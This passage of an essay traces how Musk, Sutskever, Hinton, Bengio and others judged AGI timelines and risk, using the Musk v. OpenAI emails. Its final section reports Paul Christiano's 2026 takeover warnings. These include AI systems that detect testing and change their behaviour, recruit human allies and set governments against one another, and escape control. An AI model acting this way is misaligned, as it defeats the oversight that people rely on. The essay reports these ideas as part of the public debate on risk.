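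In the same email, Sutskever predicted that in as little as four years, overnight experiments would be so large that, with the right algorithm, there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He thought finding that algorithm might take another two to four years. This is the closest the emails come to linking games with a sudden change, though he didn't discuss what would happen after AGI arrived. Sutskever also expected robotics to be completely solved within three years, and OpenAI to solve "adversarial examples", inputs designed to fool a neural network, by the end of August. Neither happened. The email was partly a funding request, in which he asked for an increase from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 and enough money to double the staff within eighteen months.

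Zilis's April 2018 message is the only one to report that game results changed people's minds about dates. It is third-hand, because Zilis was telling Musk what Altman had told her about his employees, and she wrote that the gains were "apparently" causing the worry. It still deserves some weight. The employees were watching the system improve from week to week, and neither Altman nor Zilis had an obvious reason to invent the employees' worry, although the same message discusses raising money.

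OpenAI soon shifted its focus from games to language. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that the company would call that line of research complete after one last Dota tournament, and that it was making fast progress on language. The models that made OpenAI famous learned mainly from human writing, not from self-play, but the learning algorithm that trained the Dota player later helped to train chatbots from people's feedback.

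### What the lawsuit left out

OpenAI and Musk released these messages to win a legal argument about money and control, which affected what the public could see. OpenAI's largest selection, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), introduces Musk's "triggering event" email by saying that OpenAI's program had beaten the world's best Dota players that day. The email doesn't mention Dota, and OpenAI blacked out the line before it. The timing makes OpenAI's reading likely, but readers can't check it.

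In one case a deletion hid the connection with games entirely. On 26 December 2018 Musk wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of someone whose name is blacked out in OpenAI's version, and a link to an article followed. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* gives the version from the court documents, in which the name is Demis and the link leads to a New York Times article about AlphaZero's success at chess. "And they are doing a lot more than this," Musk added. This is the clearest evidence that a game result added to his private fear of DeepMind.

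Some important conversations probably left no record. In February 2018 Zilis wrote to Musk that there was little chance of a good future unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could do so meaningfully and suggested they talk by phone that night. DeepMind was not a party to the case, so the published messages contain much about what others feared Hassabis would do and very little from him.

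Private messages aren't necessarily more candid than public statements. Sutskever and Brockman were emailing Elon Musk, who funded OpenAI, and they admitted in September 2017 that they had kept quiet about their worries because they were afraid of losing him.

The trial, held in Oakland in spring 2026, did little to establish what anyone had believed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the judge did not want a debate about the dangers of AI. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted profit and control. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

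### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

People who warn about AI can gain attention, money and staff. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) listed fifteen outlets that had covered the open letter, then announced Musk's $10 million gift. Musk wrote about OpenAI's launch announcement, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Brockman later called the moral high ground "our biggest tool". He also told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people were keen to invest.

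These incentives give people at least as much reason to say that AI is important and near as to say that it is dangerous, and they don't show that anyone was lying. In private messages, Musk expressed the same fears as in his speeches, often in stronger terms. While planning OpenAI in November 2015, he wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). He seems to have been sincere, though sincere fear of a technology doesn't rule out wanting to own it.

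Researchers had reasons to understate the danger as well. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of sceptics' arguments, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists several, including careers, share options and fear of regulation. His best evidence is that, after a paper on how someone might deliberately build a malicious AI, senior researchers contacted its authors to say that such publications could harm AI's funding. He does not name these researchers or say how many there were. Yampolskiy works on AI safety himself and compares some of his opponents to people who deny climate change, so he is not a neutral judge of their motives.

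There may also be a selection effect. In the 2015 Slashdot discussion that DaveS7 started, one commenter argued that people who think AI research is a terrible idea do not become AI researchers, so asking AI researchers whether their field is dangerous gives a biased answer. Another replied that this reasoning would rule out the best-informed people on any subject, and that an accusation of bias needs evidence about the particular person. Both points are sound. Safety research has the opposite selection effect, since people who think there is nothing to worry about rarely enter that field.

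Sutskever and Brockman suggested a different explanation in their September 2017 email. They wrote that many experts dismissed safety because they did not really believe they would ever build AGI. If so, these experts were not hiding a fear of the technology, and their views would probably change when AGI began to look possible.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Something similar happened to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on neural networks. Both had signed the 2015 letter. That year Hinton told The New Yorker that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and that he was pessimistic about what people would do with it. He therefore already accepted the first claim, and only his view of the second changed.

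In May 2023 Hinton announced that he had left Google. He told The New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He now estimated five to twenty years, without much confidence. He had changed his mind because language models seemed to learn a great deal with far fewer connections than a brain has, and because thousands of copies of one model could share what each had learned, which people can't do. He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google. His explanation is better evidence of pressure to keep quiet than a general theory about salaries, though he also said that Google had acted responsibly.

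Bengio was sceptical about rapid takeoff in 2015. In March 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that summer he too wrote that human-level AI might be five to twenty years away. He attributed the change to ChatGPT and its successors. He also said he had found it hard to accept that his life's work might do harm, and thought this was partly why he had avoided the arguments earlier. Neither he nor Hinton gave AlphaGo, which had played its match in Seoul seven years before, as the reason for changing his mind.

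LeCun did not join them. He continued to say that language models did not understand the physical world and that fears of extinction were overblown, so three people with similar expertise and evidence reached very different conclusions.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

Paul Christiano, who had argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be slower, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 as Hinton's guest. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and a president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the American military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

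He put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover requires such a system, the two figures together imply that he thought its creation would lead to one about 30% of the time:

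0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.3

Christiano's view of takeoff also appears to have changed. In 2018 he thought a fast takeoff was less likely than a slow one, but he has since described an "intelligence explosion" that might begin within months. His definition of a slow takeoff requires a four-year doubling of the economy, which has not happened, so superintelligence that arrived within a year and quickly doubled the world's output would count as a fast takeoff.

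His reasons concern current AI systems and do not rely on Go, Dota or StarCraft. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his point that systems can notice when people are testing them and adjust their behaviour, so a good test result may mean little. He also argued that a capable system could recruit human allies and set governments, companies and the public against one another. In the interview, he said that no known method had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

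Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen. He was warning against the product of an organisation he helps to oversee, so simple incentives do not easily explain his position. He wanted the laboratories to stop work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research from theft. Hinton agreed with him about the urgency. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported Hinton as saying that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.
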